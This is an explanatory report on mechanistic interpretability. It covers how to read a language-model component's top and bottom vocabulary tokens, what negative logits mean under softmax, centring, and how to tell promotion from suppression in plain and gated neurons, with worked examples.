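# Negative logits, bottom-ranked tokens and components that suppress tokens in language models

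## What are a component's top and bottom tokens?

A language model such as GPT-2 takes a text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It computes these probabilities by adding together vectors from thousands of internal components. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what these components do. One of the methods that needs the least compute is to multiply the vector from a single component by the model's output matrix. This gives one number for each token in the vocabulary. The tokens with the highest numbers are the component's top tokens, and those with the lowest are its bottom tokens.

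In this report, "component" can mean an attention head, an MLP layer or a single neuron inside an MLP layer, since each adds a vector to the same running total.

### From text to logits

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies one attention head in GPT-2 Small and uses the prompt "All's fair in love and" as an example. With 12 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the model is old and tiny by present standards, but much of the most detailed work on suppression concerns it.

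The model splits the prompt into tokens and looks up each one in an embedding matrix, which holds a vector of 768 numbers for every token in the vocabulary. It then adds a vector that encodes the token's position, and the sum is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. Each layer has an attention block followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network). Each block reads the stream and adds its output back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream does no processing of its own, and whatever a component writes there stays until another component writes its negative.

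The prediction for the word after "and" comes from the stream at the position of "and". After the last layer the model normalises the vector there: it subtracts the mean of the 768 entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. It then multiplies by the unembedding $W_U$, a matrix with one row of 768 numbers for each token. The dot product of a token's row $u_t$ with the normalised vector is that token's logit $\ell_t$, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

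$$\ell_t = u_t \cdot \mathrm{LN}(x_{\text{final}}), \qquad p_t = \frac{e^{\ell_t}}{\sum_s e^{\ell_s}}$$

Because $x_{\text{final}}$ is a sum, each logit splits into a sum as well. If $x_0$ is the starting vector, $o_c$ the output of component $c$ at this position and $s$ the standard deviation used in the normalisation, then

$$\ell_t = \frac{1}{s}\Big(u_t \cdot x_0 + \sum_c u_t \cdot o_c\Big) + \text{a constant for token } t$$

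Here $u_t$ includes the learned scale and the subtraction of the mean. The term $u_t \cdot x_0$ is the current token's contribution before any layer acts on it. According to Elhage and colleagues, this term tends to represent word-pair statistics, such as how often "Obama" follows "Barack". Every other term comes from a component.

The divisor $s$ in this formula depends on the whole vector, so removing one component changes the scale of all the others. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent textbook-style treatment, includes the normalisation in its formula for the output and then calls the final logit a linear function of the layers' outputs. That is true only if $s$ is fixed at its value on the prompt, and researchers generally fix it there or leave the normalisation out. This does little harm when reading a ranking, because $s$ is one positive number shared by all tokens and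 so rescales a component's contributions without changing their order.

### What heads and neurons write

Attention heads are the components that carry information from one position to another. Elhage and colleagues divide a head into two circuits. The QK circuit (for "query" and "key") decides where the head looks. At "and", it scores each position up to and including the current one, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights. The OV circuit ("output" and "value") decides what the head writes once it has looked somewhere. It passes the stream at each attended position through a fixed matrix and adds up the results in proportion to the attention. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) gives a formula for the output of a head at position $i$ that amounts to

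$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$ and $x_j$ is the residual stream at $j$ as the head receives it.

The two circuits are separable in that, once a head attends to a source token by a given amount, its effect on the logits depends only on the residual stream at that token. Elhage and colleagues found odd side effects of this in one-layer models. If a head raises "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at", it must also raise "bay" after "keep … in", because its OV circuit has no access to the "in" or "at".

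Multiplying a head's OV matrix by the embedding and unembedding matrices, $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, gives a token-by-token table, which has about 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of about 50,000. The column for "love" lists how much the head adds to each logit if it attends only to "love". A head therefore has a separate top list and bottom list for every token it might attend to. In the one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined, 10 of the 12 heads were mainly copying heads, which raise the logit of whatever token they attend to. In deeper models, the residual stream at a source position contains more than the raw embedding by the time a late head reads it, so McDougall and colleagues used the embedding as transformed by the first MLP layer.

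A plain MLP neuron has an input vector $k$, a bias $b$ and an output vector $w$. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) describes how the neuron computes an activation $a = \sigma(k \cdot x + b)$, where $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function (GELU in GPT-2), and writes $a\,w$ to the residual stream. The MLP layer's output is the sum of these products over all its neurons (3,072 per layer in GPT-2 Small), plus a constant. After training, $w$ is fixed and only $a$ changes from text to text, so a neuron has one ranking of the vocabulary, while an attention head has tens of thousands. Many newer models use gated neurons, whose activation can be strongly negative, and a negative activation reverses the ranking.

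A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to express a model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary, each scaled by an activation that is usually non-negative. Each direction is called an SAE feature. We can apply the unembedding to a feature in the residual stream, just as we can to a neuron's output vector.

### Sorting the vocabulary

The vocabulary projection of an output vector $w$ is the unembedding times that vector:

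$$z = W_U\, w, \qquad z_t = u_t \cdot w$$

The vector $z$ contains one number, $z_t$, for each token $t$. Sorting the tokens by $z_t$ from high to low puts the top tokens first and the bottom tokens last. As an example, suppose a model has two numbers in its residual stream and four tokens in its vocabulary, and let the output vector be $w = (-1, 1)$.

| Token | Row of the unembedding | Score $z_t$ |
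|---|---|---|
| peace | (1, 2) | 1 |
| war | (1, 1) | 0 |
| the | (0, −1) | −1 |
| love | (3, −1) | −4 |

The top token is "peace" and the bottom token is "love". An activation of 2 would double all four scores without changing their order. The score with the largest absolute value is at the bottom, so someone who printed only the first line of the table would miss it and describe this component as one that writes "peace".

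Real lists can look much the same. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied OPT models with between 125 million and 66 billion parameters. One neuron in the largest model fires on the word "school" in its various spellings. Its top tokens are "girl", "boy", "House" and "district", all plausible continuations of "school", with scores of about 0.1. Its bottom tokens are "School", "SCHOOL" and other forms of the same word, with scores down to −0.15. The top list shows fairly well which tokens the neuron raises, but not that the same vector points more strongly away from the word that activates the neuron.

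One can project either a weight vector or a component's output in this way. Projecting a weight vector, as with the "school" neuron, requires no text. Projecting the output that a component produced on some prompt gives its contributions to the logits on that prompt, and is called direct logit attribution. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, connect the two for neurons. The score $u_t \cdot w$ depends only on the weights, while the activation varies with the input but is the same for every token in the vocabulary. Apart from the effect of normalisation, the neuron adds the product of the two to the token's logit.

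### Direct effect and mean ablation

A component's direct effect is the effect its output has on the final logits without passing through any later component. This is the term $u_t \cdot o_c / s$ in the sum above. Most components also have indirect effects, because later heads and neurons take the residual stream as input. A head in an early layer may write a vector that has little direct effect on the logits but strongly affects a head five layers later. The early head's vocabulary projection would then be accurate but would describe an unimportant part of what the head does. According to *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), direct logit attribution measures the direct effect of components, and the method does not check whether that effect is the important one.

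To check that, researchers remove a component's contribution, let the rest of the model run, and compare the predictions. Setting the output to zero is crude, because a component may add roughly the same vector on every input, and later components may depend on that constant. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over many inputs, which removes only the variation between inputs. If a head contributes −2.0 to the logit of "love" on the prompt above and −0.3 on average, mean-ablating its direct effect, with $s$ held fixed, raises that logit by 1.7.

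McDougall and colleagues ablated the direct path from their head to the logits separately from the indirect paths through later components. Most of the head's effect on the model's loss, the penalty for assigning low probability to the correct next token, ran along the direct path. For this head, at least, the vocabulary projection therefore describes the path that carries most of the effect. The head is in the second-to-last layer, where such a result is more likely than in the early layers.

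### How the top list became the standard reading

The practice goes back to a 2020 blog post that introduced the logit lens. This method applies the model's final unembedding to the residual stream after each layer, to see what the model would predict if it ended there. The post's main display was a grid with the single highest-ranked token in each cell. Showing only the top token suits that purpose, because the whole residual stream is the model's running prediction and the reader wants to know its leading candidate.

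Researchers then extended the same practice to individual weight vectors. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, multiplied each neuron's output vector by the output embedding and applied a softmax, which treats the vector as though it were a prediction of the next token. They compared the top-ranked token with the token that followed the text that activated the neuron most. The two almost never agreed in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the agreement climbed to 3.5%, against 0.0004% for a random guess from the vocabulary. They suggest that the lower layers may not work in the same space as the output embedding, in which case the top and bottom tokens for those layers would reveal little.

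The 2022 paper replaced the single top token with a list. Geva and colleagues sampled ten output vectors per layer from that model and from GPT-2, and had graduate students in language processing look for patterns among the 30 highest-scoring tokens of each. A pattern had to cover at least four tokens. The annotators matched 55.1% of the top tokens to some concept in the Wikipedia model and about 37% in GPT-2, with lists such as "drinks, coffee, tea, soda". For random vectors with similar statistics the figures were 22.7% and 16%. The real vectors are clearly richer than noise, though the random ones are a reminder of how readily people find a theme in thirty words. The annotators did not see the 30 lowest-scoring tokens, so the exercise could not reveal whether those formed patterns too. (The paper also argued, from a separate analysis of scores, that feed-forward layers build predictions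 mainly by promoting tokens, a view that later findings about individual neurons complicate.)

Voita and colleagues noted in 2023 that earlier work had understood a neuron's influence only through its top projections, and they reported both the top and bottom ones. Current definitions generally include both. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) define the vocabulary projection so that the highest values mark the tokens a neuron promotes and the lowest mark the tokens it suppresses. But to get a verbal description of a direction their method extracts, they give a language model the direction's top 50 tokens and texts that activate the direction.

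A list of top tokens is a reasonable summary of a component that mainly raises the scores of some tokens, but some components mainly lower scores. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in GPT-2 that lowers the probability of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, that is, years. The attention head that McDougall and colleagues studied attends to "love" in "All's fair in love and" and lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war". In both cases, the tokens that explain the component are at the bottom of its projection. Any component has a top thirty among the roughly fifty thousand tokens, so a reader who sees only that list can't tell that the component mainly suppresses tokens.

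## What does a negative logit mean?

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so a token with a logit of −7 may be the most probable in the vocabulary. Likewise, a component that adds −2 to a token's logit lowers that token's probability only if the other tokens, on the whole, receive more than −2. A negative score at the bottom of a component's ranking therefore does not by itself mean that the component makes that token less likely.

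### Only differences between logits count

Suppose the vocabulary had only five tokens and, after "All's fair in love and", the logits were 3 for "love", 2.5 for "war", 1 for "peace" and 0 for both "money" and "the". The exponentials of these logits are 20.1, 12.2, 2.7, 1 and 1, which sum to 37.0. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives "love" a probability of 0.54 and "war" 0.33.

Subtracting 10 from all five logits divides every exponential by $e^{10}$. It divides the sum by the same amount, so the probabilities stay where they were. For any constant $c$,

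$$\frac{e^{\ell_i + c}}{\sum_s e^{\ell_s + c}} = \frac{e^{c}\,e^{\ell_i}}{e^{c}\sum_s e^{\ell_s}} = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_s e^{\ell_s}}$$

"Love" now has a logit of −7, but its probability is still 0.54. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, $p_i / p_j = e^{\ell_i - \ell_j}$. The logit for "love" is 0.5 higher than the logit for "war", so "love" is 1.65 times as likely.

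A component could subtract 2 from the logit of "love" and leave the other four tokens unchanged. Another component could instead add 2 to the logit of each of the other four and leave "love" unchanged.

| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after −2 on "love" | Logit after +2 on the other four | Probability after either write |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| love | 3 | 0.54 | 1 | 3 | 0.14 |
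| war | 2.5 | 0.33 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 0.62 |
| peace | 1 | 0.07 | 1 | 3 | 0.14 |
| money | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 2 | 0.05 |
| the | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 2 | 0.05 |

The two columns of logits differ by 2 in every row, so they give the same probabilities. The two components therefore have the same effect on the prediction, even though only one of their projections contains a negative number.

### Centring

To compare such projections, researchers fix the zero point by subtracting the mean over the vocabulary. The mean of (−2, 0, 0, 0, 0) is −0.4 and the mean of (0, 2, 2, 2, 2) is 1.6, so both vectors centre to −1.6 on "love" and +0.4 on each other token. In a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, lowering one token's logit by 2 moves the mean by about 0.00004, so the centred values would be almost exactly −2 for "love" and 0 for everything else. Centring can change which tokens have a minus sign, but it doesn't change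 their order, so the top and bottom lists stay the same.

One can centre the unembedding instead of each projection. If $\bar u$ is the average of the unembedding's rows, then

$$z_t - \frac{1}{V}\sum_s z_s = (u_t - \bar u)\cdot w$$

where $V$ is the number of tokens. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) shows that softmax gives the same output with either the original or the centred matrix. The formula also explains where a shared shift comes from. If the rows have a direction in common, any component that writes along that direction adds a similar amount to every logit. Gurnee and colleagues centre the unembedding before they compute any statistics on neurons.

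The average logit of a trained model need not be near zero. In the experiments of *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026), two common methods of controlling logits during training left the average negative. One of them, z-loss, penalises the model when the softmax denominator differs from 1. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) points out that centring the logits changes this penalty but not the probabilities or the ordinary training loss. A uniform shift in the logits can therefore matter during training, even though it has no effect on the finished model's predictions.

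Centring also helps with commercial models whose interfaces return log-probabilities but not logits. A log-probability is the logit minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator, and it is never positive. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) notes that centring the log-probabilities gives the same numbers as centring the logits, because the denominator is the same for every token. In the example, both give 1.7 for "love", 1.2 for "war", −0.3 for "peace" and −1.3 for each of the others.

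Experiments that remove components also need centred logits. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) tests whether later components make up for a missing attention head, and measures this by the logit of the correct token. Without centring, a rise in that logit might only reflect an equal rise in all 50,257 logits, which would leave the token's probability unchanged.

### What the final normalisation does to a projection

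The final normalisation's learned shift adds a fixed amount to each token's logit whatever the components do, so it has no place in a component's projection. The learned scale, or gain, belongs in it. If $\gamma_k$ is the gain for dimension $k$ and $W_{tk}$ is the raw entry of the unembedding for token $t$, the projection is

$$z_t = \sum_k W_{tk}\,\gamma_k\, w_k$$

Leaving out the gain can change the ranking, because the gain stretches some dimensions more than others. In the two-dimensional example from earlier, the scores were 1 for "peace", 0 for "war", −1 for "the" and −4 for "love". If the gain multiplies the first dimension by 4 and the second by 1, the scores become −2, −3, −1 and −13. All four are now negative, and the top token changes from "peace" to "the". After centring, the scores are 2.75, 1.75, 3.75 and −8.25, so "love" is again the only token below the average.

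GPT-2's normalisation subtracts the mean of the residual stream's 768 entries, whereas centring subtracts a mean over the vocabulary. The normalisation removes any part of an output vector that adds the same amount to all 768 entries, so that part never affects the logits. Gurnee and colleagues therefore subtract the mean from the neurons' output vectors too. This step would be a mistake for the many newer models that use RMSNorm, which rescales the vector without subtracting its mean.

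*The Hydra Effect* (2023) holds the divisor $s$ fixed, which is reasonable for most components but leaves out any effect a component has through $s$ itself. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium whose output vector is among the longest in the model and whose projection has the lowest variance of any neuron. When they set its activation to high values, $s$ rose sharply and the probabilities became more even, while the rank of the true next token hardly changed.

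In the five-token example, halving all the logits lowers the probability of "love" from 0.54 to 0.39 and raises that of "the" from 0.03 to 0.09. A component can therefore lower the leading token's probability without giving it a negative score, and this effect won't appear at either end of the component's token ranking.

### From a score to a change in probability

With $s$ fixed, the effect of a small write follows from the softmax formula. Start with the logarithm of a token's probability:

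$$\log p_i = \ell_i - \log \sum_s e^{\ell_s}$$

Add $\varepsilon z_i$ to every logit, where $\varepsilon$ is small. The first term grows by $\varepsilon z_i$. The second grows by $\varepsilon$ times the average of $z$, with each token weighted by its current probability. Since a small change in $\log p_i$ is the change in $p_i$ divided by $p_i$,

$$\Delta p_i \approx \varepsilon\, p_i \Big(z_i - \sum_s p_s z_s\Big)$$

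The term in brackets is the difference between the token's score and the probability-weighted mean score. Adding a constant to every score shifts both by the same amount, so the result doesn't change, which is consistent with the shift invariance of softmax.

For a write of −0.1 on "love", the weighted mean is −0.054 and the formula predicts a fall of 0.025, which is correct to three decimal places. For the write of −2 it predicts a fall of 0.50, whereas the true fall is 0.40. Large writes need the exact version:

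$$p_i' = \frac{p_i\, e^{z_i}}{\sum_s p_s\, e^{z_s}}$$

Because of the factor $p_i$ in front of the bracket, a negative write can lower an improbable token's probability only slightly. A write of −2 lowers the probability of "love" by 0.40 but that of "the" by only 0.023, from 0.027. Even a write of −100 could not lower it by more than 0.027. In a real vocabulary the average probability is 0.00002, and most tokens in most contexts are far below that. A component may therefore have a striking bottom list and still have almost no effect on the prediction, if the tokens on that list were already unlikely to come next.

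The effect on log-probabilities, which the training loss uses, is different. The write of −2 lowers the log-probability of "the" by 1.98 and that of "love" by only 1.37, because "love" is a large part of the denominator, which shrinks too and offsets some of the fall. If "the" turned out to be the next word, suppressing it would raise the loss by nearly the full 2 units. But a low-probability token is rarely the next word, at least in a model whose probabilities are roughly right.

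A token with a positive score can also lose probability. Suppose a component adds 3 to the logit of "love" and 1 to that of "war". The probability of "love" rises from 0.54 to 0.91, and that of "war" falls from 0.33 to about 0.08. "War" still has a positive score after centring, which gives 2.2 for "love", 0.2 for "war" and −0.8 for the rest. Centring subtracts a mean that weights every token equally, but the change in probability depends on a mean weighted by probability. "Love" has more than half the weight in that mean, which is 1.96, well above the 1 added to "war".

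Geva and colleagues express a neuron's effect as multiplying a token's probability by the exponential of the token's score, and conclude that a positive score raises the probability and a negative one lowers it. This is true of the softmax numerator, but the denominator changes too. In the example, the numerator for "war" grows by a factor of 2.7 and the denominator by a factor of twelve, so the probability of "war" falls despite its positive score.

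Something like this may explain one of their own results. In a 24-layer GPT-2, they examined cases where a feed-forward layer pushed the leading candidate token down the ranking. The ten largest neuron contributions gave that token an average score of +0.1. It is hard to conclude much from the positive sign, because the scores are raw dot products with an arbitrary zero point and the layer has 4,086 other neurons. But a token can certainly lose its lead without receiving a negative score from anything.

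### Telling promotion from suppression

Lowering the logit of "love" by 2 is equivalent to raising every other logit by 2, so in a vocabulary of five tokens, whether to call this suppression or promotion is partly a matter of taste. In a vocabulary of fifty thousand, the shape of the projection distinguishes the two. A component that suppresses "love" and its variants gives those few tokens scores far below the rest, which stay close together, while a component that promotes them gives them scores far above the rest. Some projections fit neither description. Gurnee and colleagues describe "partition" neurons, such as one that separates tokens beginning with a space from those that do not. One could equally well say that this neuron raises the first group or that it lowers the second.

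Two statistics summarise the shape. Let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of the scores $z_t$ over the vocabulary. Then

$$\text{skewness} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_t \Big(\frac{z_t - \mu}{\sigma}\Big)^3, \qquad \text{excess kurtosis} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_t \Big(\frac{z_t - \mu}{\sigma}\Big)^4 - 3$$

Skewness measures how lopsided the scores are. Its formula cubes each score's deviation from the mean, which keeps the sign and magnifies large deviations, so a few very low scores make the skewness negative. Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails are on either side. Subtracting 3 from the kurtosis makes it zero for a bell curve, though some papers skip this step. Adding a constant to all the scores or multiplying them by a positive number changes neither statistic. Multiplying them by a negative number reverses the sign of the skewness but doesn't change the kurtosis.

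Some idealised projections onto GPT-2's vocabulary show how the two work together. In every projection except the bell curve, all the affected tokens move by the same amount and the others stay at exactly zero.

| Projection | Skewness | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| One token lowered | −224 | 50,252 |
| 100 tokens lowered | −22 | 498 |
| 100 tokens raised | +22 | 498 |
| 50 tokens raised and 50 lowered | 0 | 500 |
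| Half the vocabulary raised, half lowered | 0 | −2 |
| Bell curve | 0 | 0 |

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the usual criterion for a suppression neuron, which is that its projection onto the vocabulary has high kurtosis and negative skewness. This means that a few values are large and negative while the rest vary little. High kurtosis with positive skewness marks a neuron that promotes a set of tokens. Partition neurons fit neither pattern, and Gurnee and colleagues identify them by the high variance of their projections. Researchers have since used the same statistics to sort SAE features.

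There is some evidence that high kurtosis indicates a meaningful direction. Avrahamy and colleagues compared random neurons with neurons from the same layers that earlier work had linked to single concepts. The median concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of the random ones in Llama-2-7B and 95% in OLMo-7B. They also found that kurtosis in OLMo-2-7B was near zero at the start of training and rose sharply early on, so the model learns the heavy tails. But the concept neurons were known to promote their concepts, so the comparison is better evidence about the top of the ranking than about the bottom.

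The kurtosis cut-off is largely a matter of choice. Gurnee and colleagues used 10 when they plotted the skewness of neurons in late layers. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, used about 231 so that no neuron would count as both a partition neuron and one of the other two kinds. That cut-off is hard to meet for a neuron that acts on a large set of tokens. With GPT-2's vocabulary, a neuron that lowered 350 tokens equally and left the rest at zero would have an excess kurtosis of about 139, which is too low. Gerstner and Schütze also found that kurtosis and the absolute value of skewness rise and fall together in practice, which suggests that projections with equally heavy tails on both sides are uncommon, at least in the model they examined.

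A few tokens can distort a neuron's logit statistics. Most vocabularies contain "glitch tokens", which hardly appeared in training and may have extremely long unembedding rows. A long row has a large dot product with almost any vector, which produces a heavy tail unrelated to the neuron's function. When Avrahamy and colleagues searched for directions with high kurtosis, the search kept ending at these tokens until they excluded them. Gurnee and colleagues compute their statistics on cosine similarities, which divide out the length of each row.

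A more basic limit is that skewness and kurtosis describe a neuron's weights, not its effect on any text. They do not measure how often the neuron activates, or whether the tokens at the bottom of its projection had any probability to lose when it did. For gated neurons, even the sign of the effect is uncertain, because a negative activation turns a suppressive vector into a promoting one. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) applies the classification to models that run the same block of layers several times. The residual stream changes between passes but the weights do not, so a neuron classified as a suppression neuron keeps that label on every pass, even one where it never activates.

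## Which end of a weight direction does a component write?

A component writes its output vector $w$ multiplied by some number $a$, and a negative $a$ reverses the token ranking. A bottom list is therefore a list of suppressed tokens only if $a$ is positive. The architecture guarantees that $a$ is never negative for some components, but for others $a$ changes sign from one text to the next. When researchers split a weight matrix into directions, the sign of each direction is arbitrary.

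### Components that only add their output vector

ReLU, the simplest activation function, returns positive inputs unchanged and returns zero otherwise, so a ReLU neuron either adds a positive multiple of its output vector or adds nothing. The OPT models that Voita and colleagues studied use ReLU, so their "school" neuron, whose bottom tokens were "School" and "SCHOOL", pushes those tokens down every time it fires.

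GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth version of ReLU. It multiplies the input by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below it, $\mathrm{GELU}(x) = x\,\Phi(x)$. For negative $x$ the result is slightly negative, with a minimum of about −0.17 at $x \approx -0.75$, and it returns towards zero as $x$ decreases further. A GPT-2 neuron can therefore reverse its token ranking, but only weakly. If its output vector scores −4 on "love", an activation of 3 contributes −12 to that token before normalisation, while a negative activation can contribute at most about +0.68.

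The analysis so far measures a component's output from zero. Mean ablation measures it from the component's average output, and relative to that baseline even a ReLU neuron can raise or lower the same token's logit. Suppose its average activation is 0.5 and its activation on some text is zero. It writes $0.5\,w$ less than average there, so the logits of its bottom tokens are higher than they would be with the average output. Direct logit attribution gives this neuron a contribution of zero on that text, whereas mean ablation gives it an effect opposite to its usual one.

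An attention head has no such activation, but its attention weights are always positive, so its ranking for a given source vector has a definite top and bottom.

### Gated neurons

Most recent open models use gated neurons, which have two input vectors where a plain neuron has one. Llama and OLMo use the SwiGLU form. With $x$ as the normalised residual stream, the neuron's activation is

$$a = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

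and the neuron writes $a\,w_{\text{out}}$. Gemma replaces Swish with GELU but is otherwise the same. Swish, like GELU, is close to ReLU, so the first factor is rarely far below zero. The second factor, the linear input, has no lower limit.

If a neuron has a gate input of 3 and a linear input of −2, Swish(3) is 3/1.05, or 2.86, and the activation is 2.86 × (−2) = −5.7. If its output vector has the scores from the first example in this report (1 for "peace", 0 for "war", −1 for "the" and −4 for "love"), the neuron contributes −5.7, 0, +5.7 and +22.9 respectively, so it promotes "love", the token at the bottom of its list.

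| Gate input | Linear input | Activation | Tokens the neuron raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 | top list |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 | bottom list |
| −1 | 2 | −0.54 | bottom list, weakly |
| −1 | −2 | 0.54 | top list, weakly |

The two weak rows matter more than the small negative values of a GELU neuron. Swish never falls below about −0.28, but the linear input multiplies that value, so a large linear input can still produce a sizeable activation.

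Gated neurons also have a symmetry that plain neurons lack. Gerstner and Schütze point out that switching the signs of both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged:

$$\mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(-w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)\,(-w_{\text{out}}) = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)\,w_{\text{out}}$$

The two minus signs cancel on every input, but the flip still swaps the top and bottom lists because these depend on $w_{\text{out}}$ alone. Reversing the gate vector $w_{\text{gate}}$, however, produces a different neuron, because Swish(3) is 2.86 while Swish(−3) is −0.14.

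One neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B has been published with both signs. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) list "again" among its bottom tokens and give its extreme activations as 5.12 and −3.48. A later tool for inspecting gated neurons, described in *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), shows "again" at the top and the extremes as 3.48 and −5.12. Both versions of the neuron have exactly the same effect on every text, but a list of only the top tokens would include "again" in one version and omit it in the other.

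The skewness criterion from the previous section fails for gated neurons because flipping the two vectors reverses the sign of the skewness. For example, neuron 30.10972 of the same model (neuron 10972 in layer 30, counting from zero) has "when" at the bottom of its projection, so it would be a suppression neuron by the criterion for plain neurons. But its strongest negative activation is −6.14, compared with 2.67 for its strongest positive one, and it promotes "when" when its activation is strongly negative.

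The same problem affects methods that start from a gated neuron's output vector. Avrahamy and colleagues apply their definition of promoted and suppressed tokens to the gated models Llama and Gemma. As they note, the gating activation is mostly positive, but the linear input can still be negative, so the product can have either sign. Their method rotates the output vector towards directions with high kurtosis while penalising distance from the original, so each direction it finds keeps the original vector's sign.

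### Fixing the sign from weights or from data

To sort gated neurons into those that promote and those that suppress, Gerstner and Schütze use the sign of

$$\cos(w_{\text{in}}, w_{\text{gate}}) \times \text{skewness}(w_{\text{out}})$$

where the skewness is that of the output vector's cosine similarities with the unembedding. A positive product means promotion and a negative one suppression. The cosine is a guess at the usual sign of the activation: if the two input vectors point in similar directions, the gate and linear inputs should tend to have the same sign, which makes the activation positive. Flipping $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ changes the sign of both factors and leaves the product alone, so the rule at least gives one answer per neuron. It amounts to flipping each neuron until its input vectors agree and then reading the skewness in the ordinary way.

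Gerstner and Schütze call this rule "not very trustworthy", and their six case studies in OLMo-7B support this judgment. The table compares the rule with what each neuron does at its strongest activation. In the table, skewness is assumed to be positive when the neuron's characteristic tokens are at the top and negative when they are at the bottom.

| Neuron | Tokens | End of the ranking | Strongest activations | Cosine of the input vectors | By the rule | At the strongest activation |
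|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28.4737 | review | top | 13.75, −2.25 | 0.53 | promotes | promotes |
| 28.9766 | well | top | 18.63, −3.66 | 0.48 | promotes | promotes |
| 29.10900 | these | top | 12.79, −2.18 | 0.50 | promotes | promotes |
| 30.10972 | when | bottom | 2.67, −6.14 | −0.45 | promotes | promotes |
| 31.9634 | again | bottom | 5.12, −3.48 | −0.72 | promotes | suppresses |
| 29.4180 | there | top | 14.41, −2.31 | −0.03 | suppresses | promotes |

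The rule is wrong about the last neuron, which Gerstner and Schütze had picked as the clearest suppression neuron of its class. It activates most strongly at the end of "here or", where it promotes "there". The cosine between its input vectors is −0.03, which gives almost no basis for predicting whether the two inputs have the same sign. If residual stream vectors pointed evenly in all directions, the probability of this would be $1 - \theta/\pi$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the input vectors. For a cosine of −0.03, this is 49%.

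Most neurons in the 12 gated models that Gerstner and Schütze examined have nearly perpendicular input vectors, and so a cosine near zero. The rule labels 1,319 neurons in OLMo-7B as promoting and 410 as suppressing. The count of 410 is rough, because at least half of those neurons have a cosine between −0.5 and 0.5, where evenly spread inputs would produce the expected sign at most two-thirds of the time.

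The calculation fails worse for the "again" neuron, because here the cosine is large. With GLUScope's signs, the cosine is +0.72, and the calculation predicts a positive activation 75% of the time. Gerstner and Schütze measured the actual frequencies by running the model on about 20 million tokens from its training data. For every neuron, they counted how often each of the four sign combinations occurred and kept the 16 strongest examples of each. On 67.7% of tokens, the "again" neuron had a positive gate input and a negative linear input, so it lowered "again". Real residual stream vectors are evidently not spread evenly, at least for this neuron.

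One label may not be enough for this neuron. In the same data, when the gate is positive and the linear input negative, the next word is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead", and the neuron pushes "again" down. On 17.3% of tokens both inputs are negative, so their product is positive and the neuron raises "again". The largest of these positive values occur where "again" is a likely continuation, for instance after "once". They never exceed 1.58, so a list of the neuron's strongest activations would leave them out. They can still matter, because a write changes a token's probability in proportion to the probability it already has, and "again" is far more likely after "once" than in most places, including many of the contexts where the neuron lowers it.

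Counting activations is much more reliable than the cosine rule, but the run took about five days on one high-end GPU, whereas computing the cosines takes less than a minute per model. A reasonable compromise is to use the weights to choose a few candidates and then count activations only for those.

### Do negative gate inputs matter?

The "again" neuron is one hand-picked example, and nobody tested the effect of removing its negative gate values. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) ran that kind of experiment on many neurons at once in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*. A pre-activation is the input to the activation function. In a gated neuron, it is the gate input.

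They first looked for neurons whose pre-activations have an unusual distribution. For each neuron, they recorded the pre-activations on Wikipedia text, rescaled them to mean zero and variance one, and measured the Wasserstein distance to a bell curve, which is how far the values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Neurons with a large distance, which they call Wasserstein neurons, tend to give very different outputs for similar inputs. In models with smooth activation functions, the departures from the bell curve were mostly in the negative pre-activations.

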